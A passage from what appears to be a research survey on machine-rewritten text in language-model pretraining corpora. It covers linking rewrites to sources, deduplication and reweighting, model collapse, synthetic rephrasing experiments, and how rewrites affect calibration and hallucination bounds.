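Pavani and colleagues first grouped each record with its single best match, then linked groups through chains of matches. They measured the effect with F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. On a collection of five million records, chaining reduced F1 from 0.667 to 0.002. On a small collection of academic references, where the individual matches were very accurate, chaining raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 by connecting records that belonged together.

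They suggest that chaining is safe when precision is above 90% and creates huge false groups when precision is below 50%. In the worked example, precision is just under 90% at a false-match rate of 0.01%, but far below 50% at a rate of 1%.

Checking groups before merging them prevents much of the damage. The researchers' program selects up to three records from each group, compares every pair across the two groups, and cancels the merge if the records in any pair clearly conflict. This kept F1 at 0.667 on the five million records. The check was less effective on a set of music records with many false matches, where F1 fell from 0.540 to 0.277.

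Another remedy uses the pattern of links. Records of the same person tend to have many strong links to each other, while a false match often appears as a single link between two dense groups. In *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, Lauren, White and colleagues (2026) tested eleven grouping methods on three simulated datasets and 6.9 million South African laboratory records. The best methods identified dense groups and reduced linkage errors by up to 66% compared with simple chaining.

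All of these methods put each record in exactly one group, which doesn't suit a record that merges several sources. A tracing program should therefore use groups only to find links that need checking.

### Legitimate texts that look derivative

Many legitimate texts would match for good reasons.

| Texts | Why a program might link them | What could clarify the relation |
|---|---|---|
| A book and its published translation | Same names, figures and order of topics | A catalogue record that names the translator |
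| Two newspapers' versions of an agency story | Same facts and often the same wording | A credit to the agency, or the agency's archive |
| Two calculus textbooks | Same topics in a similar order | Different examples and exercises |
| Two encyclopedia entries on one person | Same dates, places and names | Details that few other accounts contain |
| Two histories based on one archive | Same obscure facts, and even the same errors | Material from the archive that only one of them uses |

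It is correct to link the translation to the book and the newspapers' stories to the agency's, but treating the translation or the stories as machine rewrites would be a mistake. The textbooks, encyclopedia entries and histories may not derive from each other at all, even if they agree on nearly every clue.

Blocking makes these cases more common among the candidates because it deliberately selects texts with the same names and figures.

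Pages made from templates also cause false matches, but these are easier to recognise. Li and colleagues found groups of up to hundreds of thousands of pages that shared a structure and differed only in a few values, such as tax calculators for different places. A document that seems to have 100,000 rewrites is much more likely to come from a template than to have been rewritten that many times.

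### Deleting matches

The simplest response to a match is to delete one of the two texts, but the usual rules for choosing which to delete could remove the source. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that prefers curated documents to Common Crawl pages, and newer documents to older ones. Preferring newer documents makes sense for updated web pages, but if a human article matched its machine rewrite, the pipeline would usually keep the rewrite.

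Deleting duplicates may not help even when the matches are correct. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) used MinHash to remove near-duplicates across 96 Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, but models trained on the remaining text were hardly better than models trained without deduplication.

To find out why, the researchers trained one model on the 10% of a 2013 snapshot that deduplication had kept, and another on the 90% it had removed, which they first deduplicated separately within that snapshot. The removed text produced the better model, and the kept text had more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists. Good pages presumably stay online and appear in later crawls, so a page found only in an old crawl is more likely to be junk.

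Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, while deduplicating them together left 4 trillion, and the larger set produced better models. Penedo and colleagues suspect that the main benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

Later tests were more favourable to deduplication across crawls. *Primus* (2025) reports that deduplication cut a sample of FineWeb's cybersecurity pages from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. A model trained on the deduplicated sample did much better on cybersecurity questions than one trained on 0.23 billion tokens drawn at random from the original sample. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that removing duplicates across all crawls in each language generally improved models, though the gain varied greatly between languages. Repeating some documents,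 according to how many duplicates each had originally had, also helped in languages where deduplication had made little difference.

These experiments removed texts with similar wording, so they do not establish the effect of removing rewrites. They suggest that a developer should test how removal affects a trained model before deleting every match.

Keeping one version per work would be better than keeping the newest text, because the developer could choose the source and delete its rewrites. However, the source might not be in the corpus. If ten machine summaries of a missing book match one another, deleting all ten could remove the book's content, so keeping the most complete summary would probably be better.

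Deletion also does more harm when matching is less precise. In the worked example, with a false-match rate of 1%, deleting one text from every matched pair could remove up to 100 million unrelated documents, a tenth of the corpus, to eliminate eight million rewrites. Hu and colleagues point out that a wrong match can remove distinct training data, whereas a missed match only leaves some redundancy.

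### Reducing the weight of matches

A developer can instead keep every document but train on some of them less often. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, did this without matching documents at all. They trained a simple model to predict each token from the three before it, and used the predictions to measure how common a document's wording was. The weight of a document is:

weight = C × (1/p)^T

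Here p is the geometric mean of the document's token probabilities, T controls how much extra weight rare wording gets, and C scales the weights to add up to one. In the main experiments, the researchers sorted documents into 20 groups and gave the group with the rarest wording ten times the weight of the group with the most common wording.

They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens of web text and tested them on 12 tasks. Average accuracy was 36.8% without deduplication, 37.4% with ordinary deduplication and 38.6% with reweighting. When they reweighted text that other developers had already deduplicated, models needed 26% to 39% fewer training steps to predict text equally well. The comparison with ordinary deduplication is not perfectly fair, because the deduplicated dataset came from a separate project that had also cleaned the text in other ways.

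SoftDedup measures wording, so it would not reliably give rewrites less weight. A paraphrase in unusual language could even receive more weight than its source. A linkage program could instead set weights from match probabilities. If a book has ten suspected rewrites, each with a 95% probability of deriving from it, the developer could give the book a weight of 1 and each rewrite 0.05. Together the eleven texts would count as 1.5 documents. An unrelated text with a match probability of 60% would keep a weight of 0.4 instead of being removed.

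### Agreement as a sign of quality

Some developers do the opposite and favour text that appears more than once. Alrashed and Orabona did this with documents found in at least two public datasets. They trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens and compared them with models trained on the best single dataset. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, scores rose from 0.154 to 0.161 in Arabic, from 0.194 to 0.204 in Turkish and from 0.080 to 0.087 in Hindi. In Hindi, models trained on all the datasets, combined and deduplicated, scored slightly higher, at 0.089.

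The best single Arabic dataset was also one of the most distinctive, and 94% of its documents survived deduplication against the others. The researchers conclude that documents found in several datasets are reliably good, but that documents found in only one are not necessarily bad.

Their method counts how many teams kept a page, not how many websites repeated its content. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) came closer to counting repetition by giving a document more weight if it had more near-duplicates. It capped the weight for very large groups of near-duplicates, which are usually spam or boilerplate.

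Such counts are useful only if copying reflects a judgement about quality. An editor's decision to reprint an article is some evidence that the article is good, but ten AI imitations of Stern's book are evidence that someone expected to make money from them. Most pipelines would not count these imitations as duplicates because their wording differs, but a pipeline that matched content could. If it then gave larger groups of matches more weight, it would give the most weight to the books that people had rewritten most. A developer could avoid this by counting only copies that predate language models.

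### Keeping matches with a label

A developer can also leave the corpus intact and record the suspected matches. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* has an option to keep all duplicates and label each document with its group and the group's size. Penedo and colleagues report that the developers of RedPajama v2, an earlier web dataset, released it with exact and near duplicates labelled rather than removed. Others could then decide which documents to use.

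While the precision of linkage on a whole corpus is unknown, the most sensible response to a match is to label it, because a wrong label is easier to correct than a wrong deletion, which may be permanent. For a machine rewrite, a useful label would include the suspected source, the match probability, the type of relation and the evidence about dates. If tests found a precision near 89%, it would be reasonable to give matches less weight in training as well as labeling them. Deletion should probably be reserved for near-certain matches whose source is also in the corpus.

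Labelling a text as a machine rewrite would not settle how much a model should learn from it. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which generator had written passages about financial risk. It was 98.7% accurate on the original passages but 53.1% accurate after paraphrasing. Armstrong then used source information to select generated text for three rounds of retraining, and found no proof that this information was enough to predict how well later models would do. The classifier identified generators, not the human works behind the passages, so a link to a source work might be more useful, though its value for training would depend on whether rewrites harm a model.

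## Whether rewrites make models less capable

Researchers disagree about whether training language models on model output makes them worse. Some think each generation of models trained on its predecessors' text loses a little knowledge of the world, so machine rewrites make a pretraining corpus worse. Others think much of the web is badly written, and that having a model rewrite it is a cheap way to improve the corpus. Experiments support both views, but they were run under very different conditions.

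### How repeated training loses rare cases

The first view draws mostly on *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in 2023. Suppose one sentence in a corpus of a million mentions the Arden mill fire. A model that had learned the corpus perfectly would produce such a sentence about once in a million tries. If it then wrote a new corpus of a million sentences, there would be a 37% chance that none mentioned the fire. A second model trained only on the new corpus could not learn about the fire, nor could any model after it.

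The table extends this calculation to more generations, each trained only on the previous one's output.

| Generations | Chance of losing a fact stated once | Chance of losing a fact stated ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

Real models also make errors of their own, because they can't represent every pattern and their training is imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and varies little.

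"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" tested whether language models get worse when trained on other models' output. It trained OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each 64-token passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. The first model had a mean perplexity of 34 on real articles, and later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

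When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly, although these models made twice as many passes through their data. In both cases, generating text by searching for the most probable continuation probably made the losses worse, because it would remove rare phrases faster than random sampling does.

Collapse is faster when there is less data. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified language model that predicts the next word from a given context. If the training text contains n examples of that context, the chance that two randomly drawn next words differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n in each generation. Ten generations reduce this chance by about 0.1% with 10,000 examples, but by 40% with 20. Text about unusual subjects would therefore lose variety much sooner than text about common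 ones. Seddik and colleagues also found that keeping the original data in every generation can prevent collapse, provided there is considerably less generated text than original text.

Larger training sets also help. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, give the example of repeatedly estimating an average from generated samples. If every sample is the same size, the expected squared error after ten generations is ten times the original, but if each sample is twice as large as the last, the error never exceeds twice the original. Sample sizes must grow even faster if the estimation method is biased.

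### Permanent error from a fixed synthetic share

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a harsher conclusion, and it needs only one generation. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, using a mixture of real and synthetic examples. With many more examples than weights, the error on real data is approximately:

error = σ²d/n + p²c²

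The first term is the ordinary error, which shrinks as the data grow. It depends on the noise in the data (σ²), the number of weights (d) and the number of examples (n). The second term, which doesn't shrink, depends on the synthetic share of the data (p) and on how far the synthetic answers differ from the real ones on average (c²). The table sets σ² and c² to 1, which is the worst quality in one of the researchers' experiments.

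| Synthetic share | Permanent error | Examples per weight at which ordinary error falls to this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 24% | 0.058 | 17 |

Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise that even a 1% share of synthetic examples eventually stops progress. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey of this research, gives the figure as 0.1%. The formula has no threshold, so both figures are only examples. Giving synthetic examples less weight reduces the permanent error but doesn't eliminate it unless the weight falls towards zero.

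The result assumes that the synthetic answers are wrong in a consistent way, so adding more of them doesn't average out the error. Careful paraphrases might have a c² close to zero, in which case the permanent error would hardly matter. Rewrites that repeatedly introduce the same mistakes would fit the assumption better.

The researchers' language experiment was small. They trained GPT-2 models, the smallest with 124 million parameters, on mixtures of children's stories and another GPT-2 model's imitations of them. Moderate amounts of imitation slowed the models' improvement, and the researchers expected a plateau with more data. However, a language model, Mixtral, had also written the stories used as real data, so the experiment did not compare human text with machine text.

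The order of training could also matter. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, proved that mixing synthetic and real data leaves a permanent error, but training on the synthetic data first and the real data afterwards avoids it. If this also holds for language models, a developer would have a reason to label machine text with a detector, even without knowing its source.

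### Replacing human text or adding to it

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the alarming results unrealistically assume that developers throw away all existing text after training each model and train the next one only on that model's output. On the web, machine text accumulates alongside human text. The paper cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that a model's average error grows without limit if new text replaces the old, but stays bounded if new text is added to the old.

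A review of 28 papers on model collapse found eight definitions of the term. Some researchers count any increase in error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. By the second definition, even the OPT-125M experiment was not a collapse, because in its 2023 version perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level.

The different definitions explain much of the apparent conflict with Dohmatob and colleagues. An error can stay bounded and still be higher than it would have been with human text alone. Accumulation makes a disaster unlikely, but machine text may still be harmful.

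Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that, in the simplest model of collapse, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse, because there is so much text. The amount of text doesn't protect rare facts, since a fact stated once has the same 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation however large the corpus is. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose some rare material, and say it is unclear how much and how fast. The results on accumulation concern average error, so they don't answer that question.

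### Rewriting to improve training text

Supporters of deliberate rewriting point out that much web text is disorganised or full of irrelevant material. In 2024 Maini and colleagues introduced WRAP, a method in which a language model rewrites web pages in a chosen style, such as a Wikipedia article or a series of questions and answers. The developer then trains on a mixture of rewrites and original pages. Rewriting was later applied to two trillion tokens for the Nemotron-CC dataset, and another method, REWIRE, was designed to make low-quality pages usable.

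In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many kinds of rewriting under the same conditions. They used a classifier to score web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, kept those that scored 4 or 5, and had a small model, Gemma 3 1B, rewrite them. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and averaged the results of 12 tests.

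| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low-quality web pages | 8.83 |
| High-quality web pages | 11.82 |
| High-quality pages and summaries | 13.01 |
| High-quality pages and Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| DCLM, the best existing web collection in the comparison | 13.77 |
| High-quality pages and questions with answers | 14.58 |
| High-quality pages and maths problems | 15.31 |

Summaries and paraphrases are the forms closest to knockoff books and reworded articles. Models trained on either scored below those trained on DCLM, but more than a point above those trained on the original pages. Repeated runs with different random seeds typically varied by less than half a point. Ordinary rewriting therefore seems to help a little, though choosing better human text helps more.

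The larger gains from maths problems and questions should be treated with some caution, because those formats resemble the tests. In a more detailed comparison, rewriting pages as tables raised the score on one reading test by 18.72 points over DCLM, but lowered it on a test of everyday reasoning from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues also checked for leaked test questions and found fewer overlaps in the rewritten text than in the web pages. But they looked for shared runs of words, so they would have missed test questions restated in different words, which can inflate scores.

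Human text remained useful whichever format the rewrites took. Models trained only on tutorials scored 12.32, compared with 14.30 for models trained on a mixture of tutorials and original pages. When the rewrites were maths problems, the difference was 0.11.

Rewriting on this scale is cheap. The final dataset, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens and took about 14,700 GPU-hours to generate, or roughly $29,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. The low cost helps developers, but it also helps anyone who wants to fill websites with reworded articles.

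Some tests of rewriting were less favourable. *RePro* (2025) reports that adding WRAP's rewrites could worsen a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on 55.9 billion tokens. The researchers suspect that the rewrites lacked variety and strayed too far from the original distribution of text, and that both problems matter more for larger models. Rewrites by their own method, which aims to be more faithful to the source, improved models when human text was scarce.

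### Rephrased text and synthetic textbooks

The largest comparison of the two views is by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 language models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Their human text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. A language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, produced three kinds of synthetic text:

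- **High-quality rephrasing** turned web pages into clear, well-organised English.
- **Question-and-answer rephrasing** turned them into conversations.
- **Synthetic textbooks** contained new chapters on topics chosen from keywords in Common Crawl. The model did not have a source page to rewrite.

In the main experiments, one kind at a time made up 67% or 33% of the training text, and Common Crawl made up the rest. The researchers measured validation loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on, on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text. The table compares one-billion-parameter models trained on these mixtures with models trained only on Common Crawl.

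| Synthetic text | Alone | 67% of the mixture | 33% of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality rephrasing | No significant improvement | Better | Better |
| Questions and answers | No significant improvement | Better | Better |
| Textbooks | Much worse | Worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text reached a given loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on Common Crawl alone.

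To predict the results of longer training, Kang and colleagues fitted a curve to each mixture:

loss = B/D^β + E

D is the number of training tokens, B and β determine how fast the loss falls, and E is the limit it approaches. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. A similar curve for model size, fitted to models of up to two billion parameters, predicted the loss of three-billion-parameter models to within 0.30% on average.

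If even a small share of synthetic text caused strong collapse, mixtures containing it should have a higher E than Common Crawl. When the researchers fitted data and model size together, the mixture with one-third high-quality rephrasing had the lowest E. This is good evidence against damage at the sizes they tested, but weaker evidence about the largest current models, because E is an extrapolation to unlimited data and model size. The curves also suggest that larger models tolerate synthetic text less well. At a fixed 50 billion tokens, models trained only on rephrased text fell behind those trained only on Common Crawl as model size increased.

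A finer search with about 400 more models covered synthetic shares from 0.5% to 100%. For high-quality rephrasing, the best share was consistently around 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small runs to 30% in larger ones. Small runs did best with less than 5% textbooks. Niklaus and colleagues found a best share of 60% to 80%, but they used different formats and judged models by test scores rather than loss.

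Kang and colleagues say the textbook results follow the pattern that model collapse predicts. The losses from training on textbooks alone fit that pattern in general, but the mixtures fit it less well. Under the formula from Dohmatob and colleagues, synthetic data should do relatively more harm as the corpus grows, because the ordinary error shrinks and the permanent error remains. The mixture with one-third textbooks was instead worse than Common Crawl at first and overtook it with more data. A simpler explanation is that textbooks cover too narrow a range of writing to prepare a small model for ordinary text.

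The unfiltered baseline also favoured rewriting, because rewriting a messy page in clear English also cleans it. Better human text would have been harder to beat, as DCLM was for the paraphrases in the other study.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' results conflict less than you would expect from the papers' titles, because the experiments tested different things. The table compares typical experimental conditions with those of rewrites that strangers post or sell.

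| Condition | Repeated-training experiments | Deliberate rephrasing | Strangers' rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | Mostly or entirely replaced | Usually kept in the mixture | Kept, though a particular source may be missing |
| Generations | Many | One | One or more, usually unknown |
| Source of the content | The model's own predictions | A page in the prompt | A work in the prompt, or sometimes little more than a title |
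| Choice of rewriter | Same model family each time | Chosen and tested by researchers | Unknown |
| Selection | None | Filters on the source pages, the rewrites or both | Whatever general filters the developer applies |

The most important difference is probably where the content comes from. A model writing from memory can only produce facts it has learned, so it tends to leave out rare ones. A model rewriting a page can copy rare facts from the page, even ones it hasn't learned. This would explain why rephrased text did better than textbooks when the same model wrote both.

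Rewriting still loses details, as it did with the agency stories. If each round keeps half the rare details, three rounds keep only an eighth. But if the source stays in the corpus, its details stay too. Suppose a book has ten rewrites, and half of them mention the forty weavers while all of them mention the fire. The corpus then contains six mentions of the weavers and eleven of the fire. The weavers are less prominent relative to the fire, but they still appear more often than they would without the rewrites. The main loss is of unrelated texts, which the rewrites displace if the developer trains on a fixed number of tokens.

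Stern's book may well be missing from the corpus. A poor summary on an open website could then be the only account there of some of her experiences. A model could learn something true from the summary that it would not otherwise learn, but the corpus would contain no better text to correct the summary's mistakes.

### Rewrites of poor quality

In all the rephrasing experiments above, researchers had models write the text for training, rather than using rewrites that people had posted or sold for their own purposes. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that there is little research on the long-term effects of models training on one another's output, which is closer to what happens on the web.

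Niklaus and colleagues came closer to testing poor rewrites by using very small rewriters, which produce much worse text than the models people normally use. These weak rewriters reduced the benefit of rewriting but did not reverse it. When a model of only 135 million parameters turned high-quality pages into tutorials, the mixture scored 12.69, still above the 11.82 for high-quality pages alone. A 270-million-parameter model writing maths problems gave 13.80, compared with 15.31 for the one-billion-parameter model from the same family.

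They also had a model rewrite bad pages as tutorials. The table shows how much depended on the other half of the training text.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low-quality pages only | 8.83 |
| Low-quality pages and tutorials made from them | 9.63 |
| High-quality pages only | 11.82 |
| High-quality pages and tutorials made from low-quality pages | 12.99 |

These tutorials are better than many knockoffs because the prompt asked for clear instruction and the researchers had no reason to pad them. An imitator stretching a few facts into a 90-page book might ask for text more like the synthetic textbooks, which did the most harm in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. So expansions are probably the riskiest kind of rewrite, and faithful paraphrases are probably the safest.

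The share of rewritten text also matters. At most about 24% of web pages contain rewrites, less than the 33% share of rephrased text that helped models. The same share of bad expansions could have a different effect, so 24% is not necessarily safe. But if the rewrites are paraphrases of ordinary quality and the corpus keeps its human text, a large loss of general ability looks unlikely. Developers probably have more to gain from removing bad text, whoever wrote it, than from removing every rewrite. In the comparison of web pages, models trained on low-quality text scored three points lower than those trained on high-quality text, a larger difference than paraphrasing made in either direction.

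### Whether rewrites pass on the rewriter's habits

A model could pick up the habits or mistakes of the models that rewrote its training text without any change in its average scores. Rewriters have recognisable habits. When Niklaus and colleagues had Qwen 3, a model from Alibaba, turn 10,000 pages into maths problems, 7,619 of the results began with the same word, "Problem:". Another model, SmolLM2, produced 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution, while all of Qwen's did. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites did better, with an average score of 16.55 across four formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen's.

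The researchers attribute the difference partly to Qwen's repetitive text, which gave the new models less to learn from. SmolLM2's training had also included rewriting, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers measured the new models' test scores but not whether their writing had become more like Qwen's.

A more capable rewriter does not necessarily produce better training text. Kang and colleagues found that rewrites by a model with 8 billion parameters were more useful than those by a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better and sometimes did worse. They suggest that the largest model's output may have been less varied or more artificial in style.

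Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Web Dynamics*, studied how models influence one another through shared text. They gave three language models a pool of 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies and asked each for one sentence on the future of Bitcoin. In every round, each model read a random half of the pool, and one answer from each was added to it. After 60 rounds, the models gave nearly identical answers, and a measure of the distance between them had fallen from about 20 to 5. By then about 90% of the pool was machine text. But Wang and colleagues never retrained the models, which were answering while reading much the same posts, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a model would learn from training on a few similar texts among billions.

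Errors could spread the same way habits do. In the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, later generations of models produced text that the original model would never have written, because they had learned their predecessors' mistakes. Rewriting should limit this because the rewriter can copy from the source, but a rewriter that makes the same kind of mistake on every page would produce text like the consistently wrong data in the theory of strong collapse. Kang and colleagues named inherited bias and false statements as risks but did not check their generated text for bias. A direct test would be to have several models rewrite the same sources, train a new model on each set of rewrites, and compare the new models' mistakes with those of their rewriters.

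## Whether rewrites change a model's confidence and factual errors

A model can become less trustworthy even if its test score stays the same, because the score doesn't measure how confident the model was in its wrong answers. Training on machine rewrites could have this effect if the model treats ten rewrites of one book as ten independent sources.

No published experiment appears to have pretrained a model on rewrites that strangers posted or sold and then measured changes in its confidence and factual errors. The available evidence comes from a mathematical bound, small models trained on artificial facts, and models trained on their own answers.

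### Measuring confidence

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

A model can have a low error even if it is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The table compares two invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

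| Model | Confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every question | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on half, 60% on the other half | 40 of 50, 30 of 50 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Model A has the lower calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check.

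Developers can correct a model's overall confidence after training by changing its temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns a split of 90% to 10% between two answers into 75% to 25%. The preferred answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Changing the temperature generally can't repair a poor ranking of answers by confidence, so a loss of AUROC is more serious than an error in overall confidence.

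Confidence is harder to measure when a model answers in sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, caution that such measures depend on how researchers define what the model is predicting.

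### Why base models match their training text

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further for conversation, tend to be calibrated. During pretraining, a model's penalty is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of yes-or-no questions but right on only 60% of them. Its average penalty is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce that to 0.673. Training favors any change that reduces the penalty, so it should already have corrected such a simple error in a well-trained model.

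The researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They assume, but do not prove, that training finds these adjustments. They expect this only when the model can predict, before it starts writing, what kind of answer it will give.

Their experiments fit this explanation. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, at sizes from half a billion to 70 billion parameters. Base models that reasoned step by step about maths were underconfident, and many models further trained for conversation were overconfident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a similar result for GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

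But the penalty measures how well the model matches its training text, not whether that text is true. Suppose a history of Arden wrongly dates the mill fire to 13 March, and one newspaper correctly gives 3 March. A model that matched the frequencies in these texts would assign each date a probability of 50%. If the corpus also contained ten rewrites of the history that kept the error, 11 of 12 texts would give the wrong date, and the model would assign it a probability of 92%. Ordinary trivia tests would probably not reveal the problem, because most texts get popular facts right.

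### Monofacts and false statements

A monofact is a fact that the training text states exactly once. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that the share of monofacts sets a lower limit on how often a calibrated model makes false statements. The limit is:

share of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)

Here N is the number of training statements, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. The more false statements outnumber true ones, the larger m is. Miscalibration here measures how far the model's probabilities for whole statements differ from how often such statements occur, which is different from expected calibration error.

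The proof uses an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. If 300 of 1,000 observations are of things seen only once, the next observation has about a 30% chance of being something new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 30% of its probability to statements it has never seen. When facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, the model can't use the training text to tell the true unseen statements from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect base models to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

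Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, list the assumptions: each document makes one statement, every statement in the training text is true, and unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. Paraphrases count as the same statement, so a faithful rewrite turns a monofact into a fact stated twice. The documents must also be independent samples from one distribution.

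Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid errors despite this limit by answering "I don't know" to every question outside a fixed list, but it would no longer be calibrated. Real training text, however, contains falsehoods, and copying them can raise a model's error rate.

A large corpus does not remove the problem either. *Innovation* (2026) proves, under related assumptions, that a model must make false statements at a rate proportional to how often it makes statements that are not in its training data.

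### Repeating facts on purpose

Because the limit subtracts miscalibration, a model could make fewer false statements by becoming less calibrated. Miao and Kearns (2025) tried this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by repeating part of the training data.

The researchers first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on film facts consisting of an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. The researchers then gave extra weight to 312 training statements, about 6% of the total. This made calibration worse, but in some cases it halved the share of false statements. The effect was greatest when there were many monofacts. It disappeared when they repeated every statement, because this left the relative frequencies unchanged.

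They also fine-tuned language models on invented biographies. When the monofact rate was about 28%, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each in the last third of training. T5-Small then made about 40% fewer false statements. Its accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed about the same as before the repetition, although a model trained without repetition kept improving.

The results for GPT-2, which is closer in design to most current language models, were weaker. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced false statements by 8% to 10%, but repeating examples at the end led to more of them. Repeating examples at both stages made little difference for any of the models.

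In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) repeated the bigram experiment with invented facts, each linking a person, a food and a place. They designated 2,000 of 25,000 possible combinations as true and trained on 200 samples, some of them duplicated ten times. The share of false statements fell only modestly, and it did not fall steadily as they duplicated more of the samples. The much smaller training set could explain some of the difference from the original result.

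Ramesh and colleagues also added random noise to the model's counts, as some privacy methods do. Like repetition, noise changes the model's probabilities, but it increased false statements because it spreads probability over combinations that are mostly false. Repetition instead concentrates probability on statements the model has seen.

Machine rewrites of popular books could act like the repeated examples in Miao and Kearns. A model trained on them might make fewer false statements when generating text freely, because it would repeat the contents of those books more often. The rewrites would not give it information about anything else. However, Miao and Kearns repeated true statements exactly, whereas rewriters change the wording and introduce mistakes.

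### How rewriting distorts the monofact rate

Suppose a corpus makes 1,000 true statements, and 300 of them are monofacts, or facts stated only once. Machines then rewrite 200 of the monofacts once each and get 20 wrong. Each of the 180 correct rewrites turns a monofact into a fact stated twice. The 20 wrong rewrites each add a false statement that appears once, and their originals remain monofacts.

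| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| True statements that appear once | 300 | 120 |
| False statements that appear once | 0 | 20 |
| Apparent monofact rate | 30% | 11.7% |

The last figure is 140 ÷ 1,200, since a program that counts statements cannot tell that 20 of them are false. According to the formula, the minimum share of false statements appears to have fallen by 18 points, though the corpus contains no new knowledge and 20 new errors. (The example is small to keep the arithmetic simple. With only 1,000 statements, the last term of the formula would subtract another 17 points at 95% confidence, but with a million it would subtract only half a point.)

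The formula fails here because the rewrites are not independent samples. This is an inference from the formula's assumptions, and none of these papers proves it. The Turing–Good estimate is of how often a new observation would reveal something not already in the sample, and the rewriters made no new observations. If another person wrote something about the same world, there would still be about a 30% chance that the corpus lacked it.

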